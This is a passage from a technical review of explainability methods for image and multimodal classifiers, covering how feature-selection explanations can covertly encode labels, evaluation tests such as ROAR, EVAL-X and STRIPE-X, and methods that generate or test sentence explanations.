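Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a precise condition. A selection encodes if, for some of the explanations it produces:

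P(label | shown values, and the explainer chose to show these inputs) ≠ P(label | shown values)

If the two sides are equal, the reader learns nothing from which pixels were chosen, and all the evidence is in what those pixels show. An explainer that always shows the same region therefore never encodes the answer in its choice, even if that region is useless.

Their example has three bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. An explainer that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 seems reasonable, because it always shows the bit that the label usually matches.

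Suppose the explanation is "a = 1". Someone who knows only the value of a has to allow for both values of c. Half the time the label follows a and is 1 with probability 0.9, and half the time it follows b, which makes it 1 with probability 0.5:

P(label = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

Someone who also knows how the explainer works can infer from the choice of a that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from c, a bit that the explanation doesn't show.

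This differs from the pixel of sky, because the shown bit is relevant. The explanation is still misleading, because a reader would conclude that only a mattered and would be puzzled when the explainer switched to b on another case with the same values of a and b. Puli and colleagues also construct a small attention network in which the most heavily weighted input likewise leaves out the switch, so attention maps can encode without any selector. They also asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied.

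### Why common tests miss encoding

ROAR, a widely used test, hides the inputs an explanation selected and retrains a classifier on the rest. The lower the classifier's accuracy, the better the explanation scores. FRESH, as Puli and colleagues describe it, deletes the selected inputs instead of hiding them. In the three-bit example, both tests give the encoding explanation the best possible score. When c is 1, the explainer selects a, which leaves b and c. The label doesn't depend on b in this case, so the remaining bits carry no information about it. Likewise, when c is 0, the explainer selects b, and the label doesn't depend on a. The retrained classifier can only guess, which under both tests counts as proof that the explanation found everything important.

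Retraining can also distort scores because the shape of the hidden area can reveal the class to the retrained classifier, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows. A later version of the test, ROAD, fills the area with noisy interpolated values, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as effectively removing this information. Removing it wouldn't help in the three-bit example, where the hidden area reveals only c, and c alone doesn't predict the label.

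EVAL-X does better, because it predicts from the shown values alone. Its score here is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, so higher is better. For the encoding explanation, EVAL-X gives the shown bit's value a probability of 0.7, while the label actually matches it 90% of the time:

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44

| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
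|---|---|---|
| c, together with whichever of a and b counts | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b counts | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

The highest-scoring explanation in the table shows two bits and doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Explanations with lower scores can encode, and the encoding explanation in the table scores higher than two that don't encode. If an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding one scores highest.

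REAL-X trains its selector on essentially this score minus a penalty for each input shown. In the three-bit example, with a perfect predictor, showing c as well raises the score by 0.12. If the penalty is between 0.12 and 0.25, the selector does best by showing one bit and encoding. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning an arbitrary code, but a large penalty can still make the selector leave out the switch.

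### Measuring the extra information

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × information the choice adds about the label

The added information is the mutual information between the label and whether the explainer chose these inputs, given their values. It measures how much learning of the choice reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

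In the three-bit example, the uncertainty about the label after seeing a = 1 is 0.61. Learning whether the explainer chose a changes it to 0.33 if it did and 0.69 if it didn't. The average is 0.51, so knowing the choice reduces the uncertainty by 0.10 on average. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, which would lower the encoding explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.48 and leave the scores of the other three explanations unchanged.

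With a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every explanation that doesn't encode. An explanation that doesn't encode also can't score worse than guessing from how common each label is, so any score below that level indicates encoding. For two equally common labels, the cut-off is −0.69.

The image test used pictures made of four patches. The two on the left were a plain colour, blue or red, and each patch on the right was a photograph of a cat or a dog. The top photograph determined the label if the colour was blue, and the bottom one did if it was red.

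| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour patch and the photograph that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The single patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One colour patch for "dog", the other for "cat" | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

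Higher is better in all three columns. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks them above the fixed photograph, and only STRIPE-X puts all three encoding explanations last. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it learned to encode and, in every picture, showed only the photograph that determined the label.

The choice of α matters more than the theory suggests. For the explanation that shows only the relevant photograph, the penalty is 0.46. Halving α to 10 would halve the penalty and raise the score to −0.64, above the cut-off. A very large α is also risky, because learned models estimate the added information, and a small error could then push an explanation that doesn't encode below the cut-off. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated explanations they already knew to be encoding from those they knew were not.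 A builder would need similar known cases to set α for a new task.

### Explanations computed for a chosen class

The explainers described so far take only the image as input. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP also take a class and explain the score for that class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this creates a related problem, label leakage.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 55% probability of showing a grebe and a 45% probability of showing an albatross. A map for "grebe" ranks the patches that support "grebe" highest and those that support "albatross" lowest. Someone who sees only the top-ranked patches might put the probability of "grebe" at 80%. If the map-maker chose "grebe" because it was the correct label, the choice of patches has revealed some information about that label.

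Carrying the answer in the choice of pixels inflates test scores. Jethani and colleagues prove that when an explanation method receives the correct label, its top-ranked pixels can predict that label better than the whole image does, which is impossible on average for a method that doesn't receive the label. They found that many class-specific methods beat the full input in this way on retinal photographs, heart recordings and hospital notes. Errors in the network that scored the selections could explain some of the excess, but it was much smaller for methods that can't leak the label, so leakage is the likelier cause of most of it.

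Using the predicted label instead removes the average advantage over the whole image. Individual explanations can still make the prediction look more certain than it is, because they can hide the evidence against it.

The remedy they propose is to change what the explanation has to preserve. Instead of valuing a set of patches by the score for one class, they value it by how closely it reproduces the classifier's probabilities for all classes:

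value of a set = −KL(probabilities from the whole image, probabilities from the set)

ViT Shapley also uses KL divergence to train its surrogate. A set of patches that gives 55% grebe and 45% albatross has a value of 0, the maximum, while one that gives 80% grebe and 20% albatross has a value of −0.16. A class-specific method would give the second set the higher value when explaining "grebe".

They computed Shapley values for this new target. On the retinal photographs, they measured the average log probability of the correct label as more top-ranked pixels became visible, using predicted labels for the class-specific methods. Switching FastSHAP to the new target raised its score from −1.851 to −1.400, the best of ten methods. A slower version, which estimates the values afresh for each image, rose only from −1.623 to −1.596. REAL-X can't leak the label in this way, yet it scored −1.879,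 lower than every method except Grad-CAM, so avoiding leakage doesn't by itself make an explanation good. On the hospital notes, several class-specific methods scored slightly higher than those with the new target.

The new target also can't show what supports "albatross" in a photograph of a grebe, because it produces one map for all classes. Jethani and colleagues still recommend class-specific methods for finding what raises or lowers the probability of one class, provided that class is the same for every image.

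### Newer attempts to prevent encoding

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) limit what the selector can see by requiring that the probability of any selection depend only on the values it shows. Otherwise, the choice could carry information about the label or hidden inputs. Their requirement is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition, which allows a choice to depend on hidden inputs that are irrelevant to the label. A selector that examines the whole image before choosing will usually violate the stricter requirement.

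Their method, SUWR, starts with every input hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more inputs, using only what is already visible, and it can't hide an input again. In the three-bit example, it could reveal c and then whichever of a and b counts. Both revealed bits would appear in the explanation, because the method had to look at them. The drawback is that the first step can't depend on the image. For photographs, the method has to start in the same place or a random one, whether the bird is in the centre or in a corner.

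*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but changes how pixels are hidden. Like Dabkowski and Gal's method, it blends a pixel with a random value rather than blanking it, but it draws that value from the same position in the training data. Random values are much harder for the predictor to detect than blank pixels, which would reveal exactly where the selector had hidden something. On the eleven-input data, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median rate of 100% for finding the switch, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 cases, while REAL-X took 76 seconds.

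The method's guarantee assumes that masks are strictly 0 or 1 and that replacement values fit the visible ones, but the working version meets neither condition. Replacement values that ignore their neighbours could be easy to spot in a photograph, such as a random pixel against a smooth sky. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage when they made the eleven inputs strongly correlated, but that is a much easier case than thousands of neighbouring pixels. In their image test on handwritten 3s and 8s, Hide&Seek and REAL-X most consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish the digits. This result is encouraging, but they judged the markings by eye.

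Random replacement doesn't remove the incentive created by a tight limit, either. In the three-bit example, suppose the selector may keep only one bit and the others become random. If it keeps whichever of a and b counts, the predictor can't tell which of them is real. When they agree, which happens half the time, it can predict the label with 90% reliability, and otherwise it has to guess. The average score is −0.51, better than the −0.61 for always keeping a. Ellinson and colleagues list both Hide&Seek and REAL-X as avoiding leakage, but the cats-and-dogs result shows that whether REAL-X avoids it depends on how many inputs it may show.

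Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, found that REAL-X was less accurate on ordinary photographs than a classifier given the whole image. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of pixels visible, it reached 90.4% against the classifier's 95.8%. On ten classes from COCO, with 40% visible, it reached 84.0% against 89.4%. They suspect that a predictor trained on random masks performs poorly on the more structured masks a selector produces.

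Another test used an evenly spaced grid of visible pixels that ignores the image's content. With the same shares of pixels visible, classifiers trained on such images reached 94.6% and 86.8% accuracy, more than REAL-X. The choice of pixels can't encode the answer here, since the grid doesn't depend on the label. A photograph is still recognisable with most of its pixels missing at regular intervals. High accuracy from few pixels is therefore weak evidence that those pixels explain anything.

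Another system in their comparison, COMET, dims regions instead of removing them. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks to dim the supposedly important regions, classifiers trained on the resulting images were about as accurate as before (95.1% against 94.4% on CIFAR-10). The classifiers could evidently still use the dimmed regions, a weakness that Rio-Torto and colleagues' faint maps may share.

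Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method selects whole superpixels and removes the rest completely. It reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 89.5% on the COCO classes. On COCO, 47% of the area it showed belonged to the labelled object, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for a random selection. Using regions prevents the grid trick, but the selector and classifier still train together, and the choice among about 100 regions per image could easily encode the answer. Their faithfulness tests add or remove pixels and run the same jointly trained classifier, which would be able to use any code it had learned.

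### Checks a builder can run

The check that takes the least compute is to keep the pixels an explanation shows, replace the rest with pixels from another photograph, and run the explainer again. It requires no training. If the explainer then selects different pixels, its selection depended on the hidden ones. Most explainers that take the whole image as input will fail this check on some photographs, so the useful result is which hidden content changes the selection. In the three-bit example, changing c would immediately expose the switch.

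Another useful check is to train a classifier on evenly spaced pixels, with the same share visible as in the explanations. If it matches the full system's accuracy, that accuracy isn't evidence that the explainer works, and selecting larger regions is a sensible next step. Masks that dim the image can be tested by inverting them and retraining the classifier. If accuracy does not drop, the mask isn't controlling what the classifier uses.

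Any jointly trained system should be tested by running a separate network on the explainer's selections, after training that network on randomly masked images with all amounts of masking equally common. A fall in accuracy as large as L2X's, from 96.0% to 11.4%, shows that the explainer is encoding the answer in its choice of pixels. A smaller fall is ambiguous, since the separate network may be worse at handling sparse images. The test should compare log probabilities as well as accuracy, because Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations matched the best explanation on accuracy but scored lower on log probability.

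This check can miss an omitted switch, so the builder should also test the explainer on pictures with a planted switch. The cats-and-dogs pictures are easy to copy, and Puli and colleagues trained and tested on them in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. If the explanations leave out the planted colour patch, the builder can lower the penalty on size or allow another region, and see whether the patch appears. If it still doesn't, the explainer will probably also leave out switches in real photographs, where nobody knows in advance what they are.

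The explainer should not receive the correct label during testing. If the selected pixels predict the label better than the whole image does, evaluators should check for label leakage before crediting the explainer.

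## Explaining a classification in sentences

Unlike a mask, a sentence can name the feature that mattered, and most people can read one without instruction. The obvious source of training text for an explainer is descriptions written by people, but they describe what they see in a photograph without knowing what a classifier does with it. Much of the work since 2016 has tried to make the sentences reflect the picture or the classifier more closely.

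### How the 2016 explainer learns to write

The explainer that Hendricks and colleagues built receives the bird classifier's features and predicted label, and generates an explanation one word at a time with two stacked LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. At each step, the first LSTM receives the previous word. The second receives the first LSTM's output, the image features and the label, and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The explainer draws the next word from these probabilities and stops when it draws an end marker.

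The label enters as a list of numbers. To produce it, Hendricks and colleagues first trained a separate LSTM to write sentences about the photographs, then averaged its internal state over all the sentences for a species. The numbers for "western grebe" therefore already summarize how people describe western grebes.

The bird collection has 11,788 photographs with five human sentences each, and the explainer trains on part of it. The first part of the loss, the relevance loss, makes the explainer reproduce the human sentences for the training photographs:

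relevance loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next word | words so far, image, label)

The sum runs over every word of the N sentences in a batch. A word that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gets 0.5 adds 0.69. The formula in the paper omits the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the human sentences less likely.

This loss alone favours safe phrases such as "a white neck", which fit many species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that give the species away. They trained another LSTM to guess the species from a sentence without the photograph, and froze it. It was right for 22% of unseen human sentences. Chance would be 0.5%, but the figure also shows how little many of the descriptions reveal. The reward R(s) for a generated sentence s is the probability that this sentence classifier gives the correct species, and the explainer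 minimises:

total loss = relevance loss − λ × average of R(s) over the sentences it would write

The reward is awkward to train on because the explainer draws its words at random. A small change in a weight changes the probability of a word, but it doesn't smoothly change a word already drawn, so no gradient can pass back through the sentence. A method called REINFORCE gets around this by differentiating the probability of writing each sentence. The average reward is:

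average reward = Σ p(s) × R(s), over all possible sentences s

The sentence classifier is frozen, so R(s) doesn't depend on the explainer's weights. Only p(s) does:

gradient of the average reward = Σ R(s) × ∇p(s)

Since ∇log p(s) = ∇p(s) / p(s), one can replace ∇p(s) with p(s) × ∇log p(s):

gradient = Σ p(s) × R(s) × ∇log p(s) = average of R(s) × ∇log p(s)

The last expression is an average over sentences that the explainer itself writes, so training can estimate it by sampling a few. For each sampled sentence, the gradient of the total loss is:

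∇(relevance loss) − λ × R(s) × ∇log p(s)

Suppose the explainer can write only two sentences, "it has a red eye" with probability p and "it has a white neck" with probability 1 − p. Let a single weight θ set p through the usual S-shaped function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and let p be 0.5 now. The rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. With respect to θ, the gradient of log p(s) is 0.5 for the first sentence and −0.5 for the second, so the average is:

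0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.10

The result is positive, so training raises θ and the red eye appears more often. Differentiating the average reward directly gives the same number, 0.4 × p × (1 − p) = 0.10.

### Five models and two bird watchers

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full explainer with four reduced versions. They scored the generated sentences with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the collection. To find the class rank, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked.

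| What the explainer uses | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only ("definition") | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only ("description") | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label, no reward | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward, no label | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image, label and reward | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

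The reward raises the CIDEr score by 12 points when the explainer has the label and by about 10 when it doesn't. But an explainer can score fairly well on CIDEr just by reproducing the usual description of a species. The label-only version never sees the photograph and writes the same sentence for every grebe, yet it scores slightly higher than the version that sees only the photograph.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the species (last column). The full explainer came first, but only 0.14 of a place ahead of the label-only definitions. That lead could easily be chance, because if both bird watchers had ranked all 91 sets at random, the gap between two versions would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The lead of 0.33 over plain descriptions is more convincing, although it still rests on two people. The paper's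 text lists descriptions as the runner-up, but its table puts definitions second. The version with the second-best CIDEr score came last, so this automatic measure is a poor guide to what experts find explanatory.

### Why the sentence may have little to do with the classifier

This training doesn't require the explainer to name the evidence the classifier used. The human-written sentences describe birds, and Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody collected them as explanations. Neither part of the loss runs the bird classifier on an altered photograph. The explainer would get the same reward for writing "red eye" even if the classifier had relied on the water around a grebe.

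The reward also allows something like the label leakage in class-specific maps, because the explainer receives the label and gets a higher reward when a reader can guess it from the sentence. The relevance loss discourages arbitrary codes by training the explainer to write sentences that sound like human descriptions. But "red eye" sounds like a human description and is still an efficient code for "grebe", even when the eye isn't visible in the image.

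The wrong-label test suggests that this happens. Given a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", the explainer generated the phrase "a red belly and a blue head". Given a Baltimore oriole and the same label, its explanation included red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's orange, so the photograph does have some influence. If the classifier mistook a swallow for a bunting, the explanation would probably include a red belly that isn't there. A careful reader would notice this and distrust the label, which is useful, but would learn nothing about what caused the classifier's mistake.

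Hendricks and colleagues reply that they set out to justify the label, not to describe the network's internal process. This fairly answers the charge that the sentences are unfaithful to the network. But it doesn't apply to the mention of a red belly that isn't in the image, because they also require a justification to mention only what the image shows.

### Checking each phrase against the picture

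Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, conceded that explainers of this kind may mention an attribute because it is common in the species, without evidence in the image. Their remedy was a second network, the phrase-critic, which chooses among the explainer's sentences:

1. The 2016 explainer writes 100 candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. A rule-based program cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak".
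3. A ready-made localisation network finds the best-matching box for each phrase and scores the match.
4. The critic reads the phrases, boxes and match scores, and gives the whole sentence one score.
5. After discarding sentences that the explainer itself considers improbable, the system returns the one with the highest score.

The critic is necessary because the raw match scores aren't comparable. A correct "yellow belly" may score lower than a correct "yellow eye", simply because a belly has vaguer edges. To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues took true sentences and swapped some of their attributes, turning "red head" into "black head", for instance. The critic has to score the true sentence at least one point above the altered one:

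ranking loss = max(0, score of false sentence − score of true sentence + 1)

Three annotators then checked sentences for 2,000 photographs. With the critic, every phrase was correct in 61.97% of sentences, compared with 52.10% when the system chose the most fluent candidate. (The running text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) The share of individual phrases that were correct rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. One sentence chosen with the critic wrongly gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit.

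The critic can also help explain why a bird is not another species. The system takes phrases from explanations of similar photographs of the other species and uses the critic to find the one that fits the present photograph worst. For a crested auklet, it produced the explanation that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) uses the same idea and also tests a simpler checker that classifies each phrase as present or absent.

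Both checks concern the photograph, not the bird classifier. A phrase can be true of the bird but play no part in the classifier's decision. Adding a long flat bill to the auklet, for example, might not change the label. The critic makes the sentences better justifications, but a sentence that describes the bird accurately passes even if it misstates the reason for the classifier's decision.

### Training on reasons instead of descriptions

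The human sentences were another weakness. For *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) asked people for reasons instead. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…" for 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, in at least ten words and without naming the activity. A second collection contains reasons for the answers to 32,886 questions about images.

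The explainer takes the image, the question if there is one, and the predicted answer. It computes an attention map, which serves as the pointing part of the explanation, and writes a sentence from the features that the map emphasises. Park and colleagues asked judges to compare these sentences with human reasons on 1,000 correctly answered examples from each collection. Training on reasons and using the attention map both improved the results. For activities, the judges found 38.2% of the sentences at least as good as the human one, compared with 22.9% when the explainer was trained on descriptions instead and 21.4% when it was trained on reasons but had no attention map. For questions, the corresponding figures were 45.1%, 34.5% and 40.1%.

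The maps are harder to interpret. Annotators marked the regions that best justified each answer, and Park and colleagues compared these marks with two attention maps, one from the step that produces the answer and one from the step that writes the explanation. The table gives the rank correlation between each map and the marks.

| Attention map | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| From the answering step | 0.22 | 0.01 |
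| From the explaining step | 0.34 | 0.39 |

They count the higher agreement as better pointing, which is right if the explanation is meant to justify the answer. But the comparison is worrying for someone who wants to know how the system reached its answer. On activities, the map that fed into the answer showed almost no agreement with the regions people marked, while the map shown to the user agreed with those regions moderately well. Training on human reasons seems to have moved the explanation towards human judgment and away from the system's own attention, although attention is an imperfect record of what a network used.

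In another experiment, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly. They saw the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, which was right half the time. With the full explanation, they guessed correctly 80.5% of the time for activities and 70.0% for questions, compared with 51.5% and 57.5% without any explanation. However, the explainer generates its sentence to fit the system's answer. When the system wrongly answered "vacuuming" in one case, the explanation supported that answer and pointed to an object resembling a vacuum cleaner. A reader who knows the correct answer needs only to notice that the sentence supports a different one. The explanations evidently convey what the system answered, but the experiment can't show that they convey why it gave that answer.

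### Finding words for the classifier's own features

A different approach gives up on learning from human explanations and looks for words that match the classifier's features. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, start from the channel weights behind a Grad-CAM map and use CLIP to work out what each channel responds to. For every channel, they collect the images that activate it most and least, encode them with CLIP, and find the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. They then add up these directions:

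description vector = Σ weight of channel × activation of channel × direction of channel

A search finds a few words or short phrases whose CLIP encodings together come close to this vector, penalizing the use of many phrases or near-synonyms. The output is a list, such as "gangly, feathered, long-necked" for an egret, rather than a sentence. Dividing the channels among the phrases can also give each phrase its own heat map. None of this requires training an explainer or changing the classifier.

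Zhao and colleagues tested the words on computer-drawn scenes, using two classifiers on top of the same frozen network, one for shape and one for colour. The Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both classifiers responded to the same object, but the words differed. For a blue cube, the method gave "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier, and it was right on all 100 test images for each. The test was easy, though, because there were only six words to choose from and the correct word always matched the classifier's own label.

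A better test changes what the classifier uses and checks whether the words change too. Zhao and colleagues trained a shape classifier on scenes where colour matched shape 90% of the time, then switched off the 175 of its 2,048 channels that were most informative about colour. Accuracy on scenes with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. The words shifted from colours to shapes, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same. The gain in accuracy isn't due to the words, because a separate colour-predicting layer had picked out the channels. But the shift in the words is evidence that they reflect what the classifier uses.

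CLIP can still mislead such methods, because a phrase may match the picture and have no effect on the classifier. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measure that effect. They fit a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's space. For each candidate phrase t, they find the direction v in the classifier's feature space that most increases the match with the phrase, and compute how fast the class score g rises along it:

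influence of phrase t = ∇g · v, with v scaled to length 1

For a photograph of a brambling (a kind of finch), two earlier methods returned phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", while the new method returned "orange mottled plumage". Across five classifiers, 35% to 49% of the top phrases from an earlier method based on CLIP similarity had a negative influence, meaning that moving the features towards the phrase would have lowered the class score. With the new method, 0.7% to 4.2% of the top phrases had a negative influence.

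The second range is low by construction, since the method picks the phrases with the highest influence. The first is more informative because it suggests that a matching phrase is often a poor guide to the decision. But influence can also mislead, because the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50 is linear, so the gradient ∇g is the same for every photograph of a given class and only v varies. Fong and Vedaldi raised the same objection to pixel gradients. A phrase can score well because the classifier would respond to more orange plumage, even if little of it is visible. Yamauchi and colleagues reduce this risk by taking some candidate phrases from a model given the photograph, but others come from a language model given only the label.

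*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also starts with concepts that a language model suggests for each class. It uses CLIP to locate each concept in the image, then keeps the ones that the classifier's own features support.

### Writing from the classifier's hidden state

*CAuSE*, by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, explains the outputs of image-text classifiers in sentences. The frozen classifier has an encoder, which turns the image and text into a list of features, and a small head, which turns those features into class scores. A small network converts the features into the first input of GPT-2, an early language model, which then generates the explanation, such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".

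Training adds two parts that the finished explainer doesn't need. One, the aggregator, adds up GPT-2's scores for every word over all positions in the sentence and converts the total back into a list the size of the original features. The other is a copy of the classifier's head, which predicts the class from that list. The loss has four terms:

- The language term makes GPT-2 reproduce a reference explanation.
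- The imitation term makes the copied head give the same class probabilities as the original.
- The interchange term makes the two heads respond alike to interference with their internal values.
- The weight term keeps the weights of the two heads close together.

The interchange term works on pairs of inputs. For the first input, the procedure records the values of a random 20% of the units in the original head. It then runs the second input with the recorded values written over those units, and does the same in the copy. If the original outputs 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for three classes while the copy outputs 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the loss pushes the copy's numbers towards the original's. This makes it less likely that the copy agrees with the original on every ordinary input but works differently inside.

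Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer has the same causal structure as the classifier when their heads are identical. The proof requires the path through GPT-2 to return the original features exactly, which a trained system can only approximate. What the loss aligns also differs from what a person reads. The copied head receives GPT-2's scores for its whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of numbers, while the reader sees a dozen words. Those scores can carry the classifier's features accurately even if the words after "because" are unrelated to those features.

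People again wrote the reference explanations, except those for offensive memes, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. *CAuSE* trains the explainer on them only where the classifier was right. Where the classifier was wrong, the explainer learns to match its prediction but has no reference explanation to learn from.

### How well CAuSE follows the classifier

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure faithfulness by changing the features and checking whether the explainer's class still matches the classifier's. For each test example, they find the nearest example that the classifier labels differently. They then search for a change to the first example's features that makes the classifier's head output that other label, and give the changed features to the explainer. CCMR is the agreement between the explainer's class and the classifier's, measured as an F1 score. The explainer's output sometimes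 names no valid class, so they take the harmonic mean of CCMR and the percentage of usable outputs.

The table compares this composite score for an explainer trained with only the language and imitation terms and for the full system.

| Classifier | Offensive memes | Does the image support the statement? | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 → 52.7 | 41.3 → 76.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 |
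| VisualBERT | 40.7 → 51.5 | 68.9 → 63.8 | 9.9 → 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 45.2 → 25.1 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 29.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 80.8 | 8.3 → 28.7 |

The full system does better in ten of twelve cases, though some of the gains are tiny and every run used the same random seed. The largest gain, for CLIP+MFB on memes, comes entirely from an increase in usable outputs from 6% to 50%. Among the usable outputs, agreement fell from 68% to 55%.

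On unaltered inputs, the full system matched the classifier's label better than both reduced versions in eight of twelve cases. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, LLaVA and PaLiGemma, to imitate the classifier from the raw image and text, and describe them as significantly worse on every measure. The two models reached an F1 score of only about 72 on memes, but on questions about images they reached 94, higher than *CAuSE*, which ranged from 61 to 88 depending on the classifier.

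All of these scores concern the class that the explainer predicts, and none tests the reason it gives. In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on, and *CAuSE* explained the answer with "because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see this as exposing a shortcut. Two annotators were told to rate 150 explanations from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on whether each one coherently justified the prediction, without consulting the human reasons. *CAuSE* scored 2.49, and GPT-2 trained with the language term alone scored 2.29. But the annotators couldn't see inside the classifier. Colouring the photograph and asking again would be an easy way to test whether the classifier relies on the missing colour.

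*WeNLEX* (2026) builds a check of this kind into the training of an explainer for chest X-rays. It generates an image from each sentence, runs the classifier on it, and rewards sentences whose images reproduce the original X-ray's features and the classifier's predicted diagnosis. A sentence therefore has to convey something the classifier responds to. The weakness is that if the image generator adds the typical signs of a disease whenever a sentence hints at the diagnosis, a sentence can be rewarded without naming the evidence in the original X-ray.

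### Editing out what the sentence cites

Checking a stated reason by changing the picture is the idea behind a test for vision-language models, which take in images and text and write their own answers and explanations. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask for the visual features that led to its answer.
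2. Have a language model extract the cited features and write an instruction for changing one of them and nothing else.
3. Have an image editor carry out the instruction.
4. Ask the original question about the edited image, and have a language model judge the new answer and explanation.

If a model identifies a man as a doctor by his stethoscope, for instance, the editor might replace the stethoscope with red headphones. The judge gives one point if the new answer fits the change and one if the new explanation reflects it. The final score is the product of the two, so the model passes an edit only if it earns both points.

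| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation reflects the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

On these 120 questions, even the best model failed about a third of the time. The exact figures depend heavily on the judge. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as extractor and judge, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop about as large as its lead over Qwen 2.5 VL. Changing the image editor affected the scores much less.

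A failure doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful. A man in a white coat may still look like a doctor without a stethoscope, so a model that used both cues could correctly give the same answer after the stethoscope is removed. The editor may also change more than intended, or the model may misread the edited image.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first two problems. An unchanged answer now passes if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what the editor removed. A separate program outlines the target object and accepts an edit only if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is loose, since an edit could change a quarter of the background and still pass.

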